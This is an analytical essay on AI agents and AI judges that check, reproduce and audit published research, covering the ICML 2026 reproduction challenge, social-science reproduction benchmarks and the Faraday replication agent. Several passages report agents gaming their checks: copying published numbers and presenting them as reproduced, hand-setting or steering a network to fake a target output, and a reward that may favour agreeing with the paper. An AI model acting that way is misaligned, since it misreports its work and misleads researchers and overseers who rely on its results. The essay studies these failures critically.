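The other study, *To Err Is Human* (2025), looked for mistakes in the papers themselves. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, who were mostly at the company Together AI, used GPT-5 to check 2,500 papers from NeurIPS and two other leading machine learning venues. They asked it to flag only objective errors, such as wrong formulas and tables that contradict the text. The average number of errors it flagged per NeurIPS paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025.

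Most of the errors were minor, but even a minor error can make a paper harder to verify. One paper gave 500 training steps in the text and 1,000 in a table, so anyone repeating the experiment would have to guess which was right. In a more serious case, one mistake in probability theory invalidated three of a paper's four main theoretical results.

Human experts confirmed 263 of 316 flagged errors, or 83%. To find out how many errors the checker missed, Bianchi and colleagues planted 90 in copies of their own published papers, and it caught 60% of them. If both rates applied generally, 5.9 flagged errors would mean about eight real ones. But the 60% could be too high, because GPT-5 may have seen the correct versions of those papers in training. Such contamination would make the planted errors easier to spot.

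The increase also appeared when the team checked only the first ten pages, so longer appendices do not fully explain it. Papers may have become more mathematical, which would give authors more chances to make mistakes and the checker more notation to misread. The expert check covered only 60 papers across all the venues, too few to rule out year-to-year changes in the checker's accuracy.

The rise is also weak evidence against the NeurIPS checklist, which the conference had introduced before 2021. Nobody knows how many errors the papers would have contained without it, and asking whether authors shared their code is unlikely to prevent an algebra mistake. This kind of checker also can't replace a leakage check, because it examines only the paper, and the civil-war errors were visible only in the code.

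### Can a checklist work if nobody checks the answers?

Supporters of checklists can argue that the questions change what researchers do before they submit. An author who expects to be asked about error bars may run the experiment more than once. An author who has to explain how the test data was kept separate may notice a leak. These benefits would not depend on anyone auditing the answers, and they would be largest for honest authors who had overlooked something, which is often how leakage happens.

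Kapoor and Narayanan say that checklists have improved reporting in the few fields that adopted them, and they cite a 2017 systematic review that associated a checklist with better reporting in preclinical biomedical research. But better reporting doesn't make the analysis sound, since a paper can clearly describe a faulty imputation. The journals that adopt checklists may also have been stricter to begin with, which could explain some of the association.

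A survey of 733 researchers who submitted papers to ICML 2026, another large machine learning conference, gives more direct evidence about behaviour. According to Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers*, 35% said that an AI tool from Google had found errors in their manuscripts, and 31% said its feedback led them to run more experiments before submitting. These researchers changed their work without an outside audit, which supports the argument. However, their answers were self-reported, and the tool had commented on their own manuscripts. A standard checklist gives much less specific help, and an author can answer it without looking at the code again.

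## ICML 2026: coding agents rerun a conference's papers

Few referees have time to run a paper's code, so nobody verifies most of the answers on conference checklists. In the summer of 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, and alphaXiv, a website for discussing research papers, tried to use coding agents for this work. These are AI systems that write and run code over many steps. The two organisations invited anyone to have an agent test a paper accepted by the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and publish the findings.

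According to a summary of Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, 1,221 participants produced 6,816 reports on 2,226 papers in 19 days. ICML had accepted 6,352 papers, by Xu's count in *ICML 2026 Review* (2026), so the participants covered about a third. They verified at least one claim in 51% of the papers they examined and fully reproduced 266 papers (12%). In 23%, at least one claim was falsified or contested. Different participants reached conflicting results on 242 papers.

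The exercise found real errors, including a flawed theorem about robustness, code that optimised a different quantity from the one in the paper's theory, and an evaluation distorted by the filler added to make texts equally long. Some authors confirmed the findings and began corrections. But reviewers found that some of the reported falsifications were wrong, and the percentages are much weaker evidence about ICML papers than they seem.

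### From a paper to points on a leaderboard

One of the papers, *Balancing Learning Rates Across Layers*, includes mathematical results about how fast different layers of a neural network should learn. Its Corollary 5.6 describes a "balanced point" for a range of values of α up to and including 2/3.

An agent assigned to such a paper followed the instructions in Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026*. It set up a logbook, a public record with one page for each of the paper's main claims. It ran its experiments through a tool that recorded every command, its output and how long it took, and wrote its findings on that claim's page. It also had to publish its scripts and data, and compare the scope and cost of its work with those of a full replication. If no code had been released, the agent had to attempt the experiments from the paper's description.

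A second AI system, the Logbook Judge, then read the logbook and gave a verdict on each claim. Under the scoring rules from Hugging Face (2026), each claim earned 2 points if it was fully reproduced or fully falsified, 1 point for a "toy" reproduction at reduced scale, and nothing otherwise. The prizes for first and second place were $2,000 and $1,000 in computing credit, subject to review by the organisers.

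ProCreations, in second place, tested the corollary at α = 2/3 for networks of 60 widths. The balanced point was a local maximum, which contradicted the corollary, and the judge marked the corollary falsified. Another participant, AceVikings, tested four smaller values of α at three widths. A result at α = 0.66 also did not fit the corollary, but AceVikings attributed it to slow convergence, and the judge marked the corollary verified. Each verdict was worth 2 points.

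A reader rebuilt the leaderboard from its public data and posted this comparison in reply to ProCreations. The same model, GLM-5.2, had judged every logbook and, as instructed, graded each one on the evidence it contained, so the reader concluded that a verdict describes the logbook rather than the paper.

### What the conflicts reveal

The reader found 405 claims across 240 papers that the judge had marked verified in one logbook and falsified in another. Each claim was worded identically in both logbooks, so the conflict did not arise because agents were testing different statements. Without duplicate logbooks, each of these claims would have had a single verdict and no sign that it was in doubt.

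Counting votes would be a poor way to settle such conflicts. Corollary 5.6 covers a whole range of α, so one correct counterexample refutes it, however many tests succeed elsewhere in the range. If three independent agents each have a 40% chance of finding the counterexample to a false claim of this kind, the chance that at least one finds it is 78%, but the chance that a majority do is only 35%. It is better to have someone read both logbooks. The person who did this for Corollary 5.6 judged that testing the endpoint was the better experiment. The error may still be small, since excluding the endpoint might be enough to fix the corollary.

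Claims about average performance are different, because a method can improve accuracy overall and still do worse in one experiment. When two agents disagree, both may have honestly reported very noisy results, and the remedy is to combine their data or run a larger test.

The 242 papers with conflicts are 11% of those examined, which probably understates how often the agents' verdicts would disagree, because a paper that only one participant tested could not produce a conflict. Another agent had verified 142 of the 267 claims that ProCreations falsified. ProCreations wasn't necessarily wrong about most of those 142, but a reader who saw only one of the two logbooks should not have been confident in its verdict.

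Agreement between two agents is weaker evidence than it looks because both may run the authors' faulty code, and the same judge reads both logbooks. If the judge tends to accept plausible excuses for awkward results, it will accept them from both agents.

### Small budgets and weaker claims

Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026) offered $20 of computing credit to each of the first 750 participants, or $15,000 in total. SAI Labs, which ran a separate study of ICML papers, estimated that fully rerunning one of the conference's most prominent papers would typically cost about $8,900, so the combined credits would not have covered two such reruns. Participants could spend their own money, but they had to scale down many experiments.

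A smaller experiment can fail to reproduce a true result. Suppose a method raises a model's accuracy from 50% to 53%, and an agent tests the model with and without the method on separate sets of 100 questions. The difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so the method will show no gain about a third of the time. With 5,000 questions in each set, that would almost never happen. A method that does nothing would also show a gain on the small test nearly half the time, by luck.

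Sometimes the smaller experiment tests a weaker claim than the paper makes. The confirmed problems Abid reports include some counterexamples that appeared only late in an experiment, so short runs had missed them. An agent that stopped early could truthfully report only that the method had worked up to that point.

In extreme cases the test has almost nothing to do with the paper. JIghomena's *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge* concerns AgentSelect, a benchmark for recommending a suitable AI agent in response to a written request. In the experiment, a language model solved four of five mathematics problems. JIghomena estimated that this would earn 5 points as toy evidence. A paper's claim is usually about what its own method adds, so a test that doesn't use the method is not a faithful proxy for it. In a logbook for another paper, JIghomena nevertheless argued that a small test of this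 kind, checking whether a model solves more problems when given several attempts, was a faithful proxy for claims about accuracy or reasoning in most ICML papers on language models.

The rules also allowed an agent to replace a commercial model with an open one of a similar class. The test still counted as a full reproduction if the model was not itself the paper's contribution and the logbook documented the change. This was a sensible way to avoid large bills, but it meant testing whether the method works on a different model. A success therefore supports a broader claim than the original, while a failure may be due to the new model. Psychologists had the same argument about replications that replaced American participants with Italians.

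### Paying verifiers by the claim

The best feature of the scoring was that it rewarded falsifications and verifications equally, so verifiers had no reason to prefer either result. But an inconclusive result earned nothing, even when it was the honest answer.

The points for the top two participants, before the organisers' review, show how little uncertainty the leaders reported:

| | First place (ai-sherpa) | Second place (ProCreations) |
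|---|---|---|
| Logbooks | 363 | 352 |
| Claims verified | 1,770 | 1,614 |
| Claims falsified | 160 | 267 |
| Toy reproductions | 3 | 43 |
| Inconclusive | 8 | 18 |
| Points | 3,863 | 3,805 |

The two participants each averaged more than 18 logbooks a day. Automated agents could certainly run that many, but it is hard to see how one person could have examined them all closely. The 58-point gap between the participants came almost entirely from claims for which ProCreations had only a toy or inconclusive result. Someone trying to take first place would have gained more by turning those results into definite verdicts than by checking whether the existing verdicts were right.

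The scoring also favoured claims that took little computation to settle. ProCreations's *Falsification logbook* reports that all six claims from a paper on relational reasoning in language models were false. The agent recalculated the figures from the paper's own tables and graphs in a few seconds on an ordinary processor, without running a language model. If the judge accepted all six, they earned 12 points, the same as six claims that needed weeks of training.

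Some of these corrections are pedantic, but a count of falsified claims gives them the same weight as more important ones. The paper reported that accuracy on one group of tasks fell by 39.7%, when it had fallen by 39.7 percentage points, or 60.4% of its starting value. The decline was real and, in relative terms, larger than reported. A more important correction concerns average scores for three groups of tasks. The paper presented these as results on small problems, but the averages covered problems of every size. On the small ones, the ranking of the groups was reversed.

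The AI judge had to rely on what the agents chose to show it. A full record of an agent's messages and actions would have helped to reveal discarded attempts, but participants had to supply one only if they were competing for two special prizes. They could also revise a logbook until the deadline. An agent could therefore keep trying until it had a result the judge would accept, and this same freedom makes a producer's own positive results unreliable. The organisers promised to review the winners' logbooks themselves, but the AI judge was the main check on the thousands of others.

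### SAI Labs and the 168 oral papers

SAI Labs, a company co-founded by the University of Chicago computer scientist Chenhao Tan, used agents to check all 168 papers that ICML had chosen for talks, about 0.7% of submissions. The agents extracted the claims, downloaded the code, models and data, and compared the results of new runs with the published ones.

Huxiu's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), a Chinese press account, reports that the agents completed 105 reproductions. More than 40% of the claims reproduced in 34 of these, and more than 80% reproduced in only eight. Qazinform gives the same counts, but out of 92 papers with at least five testable claims. The share of papers above the 80% threshold is similar either way, at about 8% of 105 or 9% of 92.

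The results depend much more on what counts as a failure. The median paper had 28% to 30% of its claims reproduced. That median rose to between 42% and 50% when the count excluded experiments that never ran, stopped early or needed more hardware than SAI had. Much of the apparent failure therefore came from claims that SAI couldn't test. Common obstacles included missing files, incomplete instructions and broken software dependencies. Four papers relied on models that their providers had since withdrawn.

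These obstacles make the work harder to check, but they don't show that its results are wrong. An agent that gives up on a broken dependency will also make papers look worse than one that fixes it. The Institute for Replication's teams fixed such problems when packages were missing. As in cancer biology, a failure is hard to interpret unless we know how competent the verifier was.

Some of SAI's findings avoid this difficulty. One paper claimed that its method trained only 0.77% of a model's parameters, but the released version trained 6.31%, about eight times as many. Confirming this only requires counting the parameters, without an expensive rerun or an argument about skill. In another case, a table contained scores from an AI judge, but the released code included neither the judge nor any program that could calculate them.

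Many other claims will be too expensive to check. SAI estimates, from Google's public computing prices, that a full rerun would cost more than $100,000 for 17 of the 105 papers and almost $2.2 million for the most expensive.

### Which papers, and which claims

Participants could choose their papers, and the points system gave them good reason to prefer easy ones. The first-place participant had 91% of tested claims verified and the second had 83%, both far above the median in SAI's study. Better agents may explain some of the gap, but purely mathematical papers also take much less computing to test than those that train large models. Tang, another participant, reproduced several papers without a graphics processor, including the one on learning rates.

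Iversen, Nasri and colleagues avoided this problem in *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing* by drawing 100 empirical papers at random from NeurIPS. Their agent compared each paper with its code and wrote runnable checks for about half its findings. It reported 609 discrepancies in the 87 papers with code. Eleven researchers examined 120 of these and judged 1.7% incorrect and 10% either incorrect or trivial. That is good evidence that most of the reported discrepancies are real, but it doesn't show how many the agent missed.

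| Study | Papers | How chosen | Standard | Share that met it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML challenge | 2,226 | By participants | At least one claim verified | 51% |
| ICML challenge | 2,226 | By participants | Fully reproduced | 12% |
| SAI Labs | 105 | Conference talks with a completed rerun | Over 40% of claims reproduced | 32% |
| SAI Labs | 105 | Conference talks with a completed rerun | Over 80% of claims reproduced | 8% |
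| Iversen and colleagues | 100 | At random | Code found for every result traced | 8% |

The two 8% figures measure very different things. A paper could meet the last standard even if its code gives the wrong numbers, and could fail it because one minor table has no script.

Reading code can reveal many obstacles before anyone pays for a rerun. In a test on papers with previously reported problems, the best agent found at least one related problem in about 90% of them without running anything, though it was less reliable at locating the exact fault. This kind of inspection could show which papers are ready for an expensive rerun, but not whether the rerun would give the published result.

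A single falsified claim is enough to count against a paper, so the share of papers counted is sensitive to agents' mistakes. Suppose a paper makes five claims, all true, and an agent wrongly falsifies 5% of the claims it tests. If its errors are independent, 23% of such papers will have at least one falsified claim, the same as the share of falsified or contested papers in the challenge. With three independent logbooks for each paper, roughly the challenge's average, the share rises to 54%. Nobody has measured the real error rate, so this calculation cannot show how many of the challenge's falsifications were mistaken, but it does show that even a low error rate could produce a large share of falsified papers.

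The total of 35,908 claims is also ambiguous. It would mean 16 claims per paper examined, but the leaders' logbooks contained between five and six. Either the total counts a claim once for each logbook that records a test of it, or it includes claims from papers that nobody tested.

Some of the claims were not results. For example, one official claim for AgentSelect was that the paper "reframes" the choice of an agent as a recommendation problem. A verifier can confirm that by reading the paper, without learning whether the benchmark works. The rates also depend on how results are split into claims. If a method beats its rival on nine of ten tests, a verifier who treats "better on all ten" as one claim will score the paper at 0%, while one who treats each test as a separate claim will score it at 90%.

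Agents are inconsistent when they have to decide for themselves what to check in a paper. In another experiment, researchers ran a replication workflow 12 times on four papers about scientific machine learning. The agents matched all 158 of the targets they recorded, but different runs divided the same paper into different targets and used different rules for accepting a match. The perfect score also partly reflects persistence, because agents couldn't finish until their evidence passed validation checks, and they replaced some of their earlier runs. The ICML challenge gave every participant the same list of claims for a paper, and nobody could have found the 405 contradictory verdicts without that list.

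## AI agents that reproduce and audit social science

Many social science analyses finish in minutes on an ordinary computer, whereas rerunning a machine learning paper can cost thousands of dollars in computing. Most of the work in rerunning a social science analysis has been getting someone else's files to run, and coding agents can now do much of it. In studies from 2026, the best agents seldom failed when they had the original data and code and only had to run the analysis. When they had the data and a description of the method, they had to write the analysis again, and they got it roughly right most of the time. When they had only the paper, they also had to find new data, and they usually failed to find all of it.

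### Running the authors' code

*Scaling Reproducibility* found that reproducibility rose sharply after political science journals adopted transparency rules. It sampled 384 articles, eight a year from each of three journals from 2010 to 2025. An AI model, Claude, directed the work. It retrieved the files, dealt with problems such as missing software packages, and decided what to try when the code crashed. Each article's original code produced the estimates and a separate program compared them with the published regression tables, so Claude did no calculations itself. An article counted as fully reproducible only if every coefficient in its main tables matched.

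Replication packages were missing for 109 articles, and restricted data ruled out another 24. The workflow fully reproduced 237 (94%) of the remaining 251, typically in under ten minutes. For an article on vote buying in Colombia, it matched 31 of 35 coefficients in less than four minutes. The other four depended on survey data that the author was not free to share.

The matching test is lenient in some respects. It ignores standard errors, so an article could pass even if the significance of its results was miscalculated. It also compares each published coefficient with everything the code produced, so a short number such as 0.03 could match a coefficient from the wrong regression by chance. People reviewed the failures, but this review would not reveal false matches.

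### Computing an answer or copying it

An agent can also give the right number without calculating it, by remembering it from training or copying it from the paper. Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) tested for both in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*. Their benchmark, SocSci-Repro-Bench, has 221 tasks based on 54 papers, with names and titles removed from the files. Ten tasks lack the data or code needed for an answer. For the rest, the team kept only results that were identical in three manual runs, so the scores measure the agents' ability to reproduce results rather than whether the results are reproducible.

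Claude Code, an agent from Anthropic, completed 93.4% of the tasks correctly, compared with 62.1% for OpenAI's Codex, which often could not get the code to run. When asked to identify the papers from the anonymous files, Claude Code gave the correct title, authors, journal and year for 11% of them, and Codex for none. Neither agent did noticeably worse on papers published after its training data ended. This comparison by date is more persuasive evidence against memorization than the identification test, because a model might remember a result without being able to name its source.

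Knowing a paper's source did affect scores on an older benchmark, CORE-Bench. Claude Code and Codex both scored 100% on its 28 social science papers, which came with titles and authors' names. After Alizadeh and colleagues removed this information, Claude Code scored 88.9% and Codex 76.5%.

The agents had a more serious problem with the ten impossible tasks, where the correct response was to report that the result could not be reproduced. The table shows how often they did this over three attempts at each task.

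| What the agent received | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous files only | 100% | 100% |
| Files and the published paper | 63% | 90% |
| Files, the paper and an instruction to favour analyses that agreed with it | 70% | 60% |

When the agents had the paper, they sometimes copied numbers from it and presented them as reproduced results. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the low scores in the last row to the instruction. That fits Codex, but Claude Code did no worse with the instruction than with the paper alone, so access to the paper seems to have lowered its scores. Yet both agents' overall scores rose slightly when they had the paper, so anyone who looked only at those would have concluded that the paper made them better verifiers.

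### Rewriting the analysis from a description

*Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an AI agent reproduces a paper's results without seeing them. In early versions, agents that could see the results often copied them. In the final version, a separate AI model described the paper's methods without giving any numerical results, and the system blanked out the numbers in the results tables. The agent received only the description, the blank tables and the original data, and had to write new code to fill in the tables. A program then compared every cell with the original, and audits checked whether the agent had opened forbidden files or typed in numbers it had not calculated.

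The 48 economics and political science papers had all passed a check by the Institute for Replication. The best agent, which ran GPT-5.4 in the open-source OpenCode software, got the sign right for 91% of the coefficients it produced, compared with 68% for guessing that every coefficient was positive. More than 80% of the agent's coefficients were within 1.96 standard errors of the published ones.

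That is a generous standard for a reproduction, because a standard error describes how much an estimate would vary from one sample to another, and the agent was analysing the same sample. If the published coefficient was 0.10 with a standard error of 0.05, anything from 0.002 to 0.198 would be close enough. Kohler and colleagues also graded each value by its percentage error, giving an A to anything within 2%. No agent averaged an A on more than about a fifth of the papers.

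An AI model traced the discrepancies and most often attributed them to the paper leaving out something the agent needed. One paper, for example, did not explain how its data coded party membership. Claude Code assumed that 100 meant Democrat, while the best agent correctly assumed 200. These attributions are only a rough guide, however. Human auditors who checked a sample of 53 discrepancies agreed that 49 were meaningful, but confirmed the stated cause for only 33 of those 49.

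The agents' results also varied from run to run. When two of the agents repeated the work on 20 papers, the results of two runs differed by more than 1.96 of the original standard errors in 25% to 32% of comparisons. A single failed attempt to rebuild an analysis is therefore weak evidence of a problem with the paper.

### False alarms on papers that people had checked

A journal that used agents to check its papers would need to know how often the agents fail on sound ones. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Automated Computational Reproducibility Checks* reports a preregistered test on 16 papers that *Psychological Science* published in 2025, all of which had passed the journal's own check by people. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 tried to reproduce the results, both with and without the authors' code. The test scored success by target, a group of values reported together,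 and every value in the group had to match.

| | Targets reproduced with code | Targets reproduced without code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 73% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70% | 41% |

Most of the failures were probably agent errors, since people had already reproduced these papers. A journal that treated every mismatch as a possible error in the paper would have queried more than a quarter of the targets, even when the agents had the code. These scores are lower than the 93% reported on SocSci-Repro-Bench partly because one wrong value fails a whole target. With the code, both agents matched about 85% of individual values.

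The agents' ranking also depends on the scoring rule. Under a stricter rule, GPT-5.5's score with code fell to 57%, while Claude's hardly changed. For more than half of the values, the stricter rule required more precision than the papers reported, which penalised correct answers. The agents could see the published values in the manuscripts, so some may have copied them, but their poor results without code suggest that they rarely did.

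### Finding new data

Only the last of the three tasks tests replicability. In *ReplicatorBench*, Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues (2026) gave agents the original paper and one claim from it. The 39 claims came from SCORE, whose researchers had replicated 20 and failed to replicate the other 19.

For 19 of the claims, suitable data were available online, but the agent first had to search for them. For 12 of these claims, the best model, GPT-5, found at least one of the sources that SCORE's researchers had used, but it found all of the sources for only three claims. These results may understate its ability, because agents earned no credit for finding different data that would have worked just as well.

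Nguyen and colleagues then supplied the new data for every claim, so that a failed search would not affect the rest of the test. In the main experiment, they also supplied code. GPT-5 reached the same verdict as SCORE's researchers on 30 of the 39 claims, and the next best model, o3, did so on 26. Answering "replicated" every time would have matched the researchers' verdicts on 20.

Thirty is a disappointing score, since running the same analysis on the same data should almost always give the same verdict. SCORE's prediction market did nearly as well on a different set of claims, without anyone running an analysis. The agents' score was low partly because they had to translate the code into Python, which prevented many crashes but sometimes introduced mistakes that changed the results. Agreement fell further when GPT-5 had to write the code itself. All the models date from 2025 or earlier,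 so newer ones may do better.

### Twelve analyses and one matching number

Even when an agent gets the published number, it may have used a different analysis. Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge*, demonstrated this with a 2022 astronomy paper about old stars near the centre of the Milky Way. The paper reported a spread of about 2.7 kiloparsecs, or roughly 8,800 light years, for these stars. The agents easily confirmed that the stars were concentrated near the centre, but they could not reproduce that number.

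The paper left three choices open to interpretation. An analyst could select the stars in three plausible ways, treat the region near the plane of the galaxy in two ways, and either correct for a known bias in the telescope's distance measurements or not. Combining these options gave twelve analyses, whose estimates ranged from 2.16 to 3.53 kiloparsecs, including one of about 2.70.

Twelve estimates spread between 2.2 and 3.5 are about 0.12 apart on average, so almost any published figure in that range would have been close to one of them. An agent that tried one analysis after another and stopped at the first match would appear to have reproduced the paper, whatever the astronomers had done.

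There is some reason to think the matching analysis was the right one. It included the distance correction mentioned in the paper, although the agents saw that it mattered only after comparing the twelve results. But the paper's stated selection rule gave nearly 30,000 stars, while the astronomers had used 18,000 to 20,000, and Wang and colleagues could not explain the difference from public information. The results might have matched because two departures from the original analysis cancelled out.

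Wang and colleagues say they specified all twelve analyses in advance and never used the published value to choose among them, though they already knew that value from earlier attempts. They also found at least one such ambiguity in 11 of 13 astronomy papers from *Nature*. Their own preprint has placeholders where the names of the AI models and the link to the code should be.

An AI system that stays closer to the published method will agree with published results more often but reveal less about their robustness, so close agreement is not always a sign of a better check. Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026), in *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, report that their AI system reached the original conclusion in 96% of cases, compared with 74% for SCORE's human analysts, who chose their own methods.

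### The audit of Saez and Zucman

The economists Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman have published influential estimates of how much income and wealth the richest Americans have, and have used them to argue for higher taxes on the rich. In autumn 2026, the economist Tyler Cowen publicised an anonymous audit that used AI tools to check 138 of their papers. Pielke describes the audit and the dispute that followed in *The Coming Replication Revolution*.

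The audit listed 147 serious problems, 53 of them major defects and 94 major contested choices. It concluded that none overturned a core result outright. The direction of the main findings generally held up, but the size of the headline figures often did not. The auditors published their full report online without the code or data. Zucman called it an "AI hit job" and noted that it appeared six days before a vote on a wealth tax for California's billionaires.

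The audit's defenders can reasonably say that estimates used to promote a tax deserve scrutiny before people vote on it. The size of the figures matters because the revenue from a wealth tax depends on how much wealth there is to tax. A correct calculation is still correct if the auditor is anonymous or has political views, and the audit's conclusion was more restrained than a purely political attack might have been.

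Zucman's complaint about timing also has some merit. To answer all 147 points before the vote, he and Saez would have had to address about 25 a day without seeing the calculations behind them. A verifier who wanted to influence the vote would have had good reason to choose this timing, though it does not prove a political motive. Because the auditors are anonymous, readers cannot find out whether they had an interest in influencing the vote. Saez and Zucman's response cannot settle the matter either, because they have an interest in defending their estimates.

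Code and data would have let outsiders test the 53 alleged defects directly. The 94 contested choices are harder to resolve, because both options may be reasonable. An auditor of the astronomy paper could claim that the published figure was 25% too high by reporting only the lowest of the twelve estimates, or 24% too low by reporting only the highest. An honest audit of contested choices would show the results under every reasonable option.

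Pielke argues that AI has made research far easier to check, and that scientists should expect many more replications. Few researchers have attempted them until now because the work is laborious and earns little credit. He used Claude Code to repeat his own 1999 study of hurricane damage, confirming its findings and extending them to 28 later seasons. He expects AI to produce false accusations as well as genuine corrections, so he wants replicators to publish enough for others to check their work. He has a stake in the argument, since he was about to release a replication that criticised two influential papers on climate economics.

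A more open AI audit appeared in Hindustan Times' *AI is swallowing maths. Is economics next?* *The Economist* worked with Refine, a company that checks research, to review 100 randomly chosen papers that the top five economics journals had accepted in the first nine months of 2026. AI models reviewed each paper, and a person looked for serious errors. They flagged 4,158 issues, but only about one paper in ten had a grave error. Refine has a commercial reason to find mistakes, but readers can take that into account because they know who did the checking and how the papers were chosen.

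Human judgement still seems important in this work. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* reports an experiment that randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams, which checked the reproducibility of social science findings with different amounts of help from AI. Teams that used AI as an assistant did better than teams that let it lead, but no better than teams without it.

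## Faraday: an AI agent trained with replication as its reward

To train an AI agent to replicate research, developers need a way to score thousands of attempts automatically. OpenAI published such a method in 2025 as a test of what agents could do. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) used a similar method as the reward for training an agent called Faraday. By their scores, Faraday replicated papers better than Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. But the reward depends partly on agreeing with the original paper, so a high score doesn't show that the paper's claim is true.

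### PaperBench and its rubrics

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents could repeat the experiments in 20 papers from ICML 2024. The agents could not use the original code, so they wrote their own from each paper and some clarifications from its authors. The team then ran each agent's code on a fresh machine to separate results the code produced from numbers the agent had merely left in its files.

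The team worked with one of each paper's authors to write a rubric, a list of specific requirements such as that the code implements a certain method, that an experiment ran, or that the results show the same pattern as the paper's. An AI judge marked each requirement pass or fail, and the score was a weighted average of the marks. Only 566 of the 8,316 requirements concerned matching the paper's results, although some requirements counted for more than others.

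The judge cost about $66 per attempt, compared with an estimated $1,200 for an expert. On attempts that people had also graded, it scored 0.83 on F1, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1. Random marks scored 0.49.

Early agents did poorly. The best in the main test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 21.0%. On three of the papers, OpenAI's o1 scored 26.6%, while people who had or were studying for machine learning PhDs scored 41.4% after 48 hours of work, counting their best of three attempts at each paper. In a longer test, o1 led at first but hardly improved after the first hour.

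Those scores are now out of date, as *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) points out. CORE-Bench is an easier test that supplies the authors' code. On its hardest tasks, the best agent scored 21% in 2024, but a model released in late 2025 reached 78%. Princeton University's *CORE-Bench Hard* has since declared that benchmark solved. LLM Stats' online leaderboard, *PaperBench*, lists a PaperBench score of 63.5% for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. That is comparable with the 2025 scores only if it comes from the full benchmark. A cheaper version grades code without running it, and o1 scored 43.4% on that version but 24.4% on the full benchmark with the same agent software.

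### How the training works

Falck and colleagues at the AI laboratory Inherent began with 100 well-known papers published between 1990 and 2026. An AI model found the figures that reported results and removed them one at a time, and the team inspected every task by hand. This produced 310 tasks, each a paper with one figure missing. The team used 242 tasks from machine learning papers for training and kept 68 from papers on AI in other sciences, such as chemistry and weather forecasting, for testing.

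The agent has 60 minutes and one-seventh of an H200, a high-end graphics processor, to run experiments that recreate the figure. Many of the original experiments needed far more computing power, so the agent is told to run the most faithful smaller version. It must also write an account of what it did.

Faraday is a further-trained version of Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small language model. It plans the experiments and interprets the results, but delegates the programming to OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5.

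Claude Opus 4.7 writes a rubric for each task without access to the missing figure, so that it focuses on the paper's claim rather than details such as exact values. Faraday never has access to the rubric. The judge, which is also Codex running GPT-5.5, receives the rubric, the original figure, Faraday's code and a full record of its work. It has ten minutes to investigate and scores each of five criteria from 0 to 1. The reward is the average of the five scores. In the later stages of training, the team averaged three separate judgements to reduce noise.

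Faraday makes eight attempts at each task, and the training compares them with one another:

advantage of an attempt = its score − average score of the other seven

If an attempt scores 0.8 and the others average 0.6, its advantage is 0.2, and training makes the choices in that attempt more likely. The judge also estimates how much each step contributed, so a crucial decision gets more credit than a routine command. When the team gave every step equal credit, training collapsed after about 50 rounds.

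### Faraday against larger models

Faraday scored higher than both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the training tasks and 60% of the test tasks. The test result is the fairer comparison because Faraday was trained on the training tasks. Three equally good agents would each come first on about a third of the tasks, so 60% is a clear lead. Faraday's average test score was 6% higher than Claude's and 8% higher than GPT-5.5's.

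Faraday's advantage seems to come from its training. Before training, the same small model with the same coding tool did worse than every other agent. GPT-5.5 still did worse than Faraday after 24 rounds of automated improvements to its instructions.

In one task, a neural network had to learn to produce a regular rhythm. When training failed, Faraday's coding tool tried to set the network's parameters by hand. Faraday stopped this and found a way to train the network. GPT-5.5, working alone, steered its network towards the desired output and then selected a saved version that produced it. In another task, Faraday repeated each measurement five times, while GPT-5.5 used one random seed. The team chose these examples from Faraday's largest wins, so they are better evidence of what it can do than of how it usually behaves.

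Faraday's scores on separate criteria don't clearly support the team's description of it as a more rigorous scientist. It led on the depth of its experiments, support for the paper's claim and resemblance to the original figure, but only roughly matched Claude on faithfulness to the method and scientific integrity. The last two of the criteria it led on reward agreement with the paper. Better experiments would produce that pattern when the original claims are true, but so would a learned tendency to agree with the paper.

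### What the experts' rankings show

Twenty people who had or were working towards PhDs ranked attempts without knowing which agent had made them, giving 117 rankings in total.

The team used the first 76 rankings to compare the rubric judge with a simpler judge that used the same instructions for every task. It chose ten tasks on which the two judges disagreed strongly. The reported rank correlations imply that the rubric judge and an expert put about 60% of pairs of attempts in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. Two experts agreed on about 65% of pairs, and two runs of the rubric judge agreed on 83%. The rubric judge therefore agreed with an expert almost as often as another expert did, but mainly because the experts agreed so little with each other. When the two judges disagreed about a pair, experts sided with the rubric judge 63% of the time, which was not significantly better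 than chance (p = .109). Agreement may well be higher on less contentious tasks.

In the other 41 rankings, the judge had scored Faraday's attempt at least 0.2 higher than either rival's. Experts put Faraday first in 29 of them (71%), about twice the rate expected by chance. This is good evidence that the judge's large margins reflect something experts also value, but as Falck and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show that experts would prefer Faraday on average.

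Neither study tested whether the judge fairly assesses sound results that contradict the paper. The experts could see the original figure and knew the paper's claim, so they too may have favoured results that agreed with it.

### Paying for agreement

The judge's five criteria are resemblance to the original figure, support for the paper's claim, faithfulness to the method, good use of the computing budget, and integrity. Suppose a published claim is false, and an agent runs a sound experiment that contradicts it. The table gives hypothetical scores for this case, assuming full marks on the last three criteria.

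| Result of the experiment | Resemblance | Support for claim | Average of all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirms the paper | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Contradicts the paper and earns nothing for resemblance or support | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Contradicts the paper but has the right panels and axes | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
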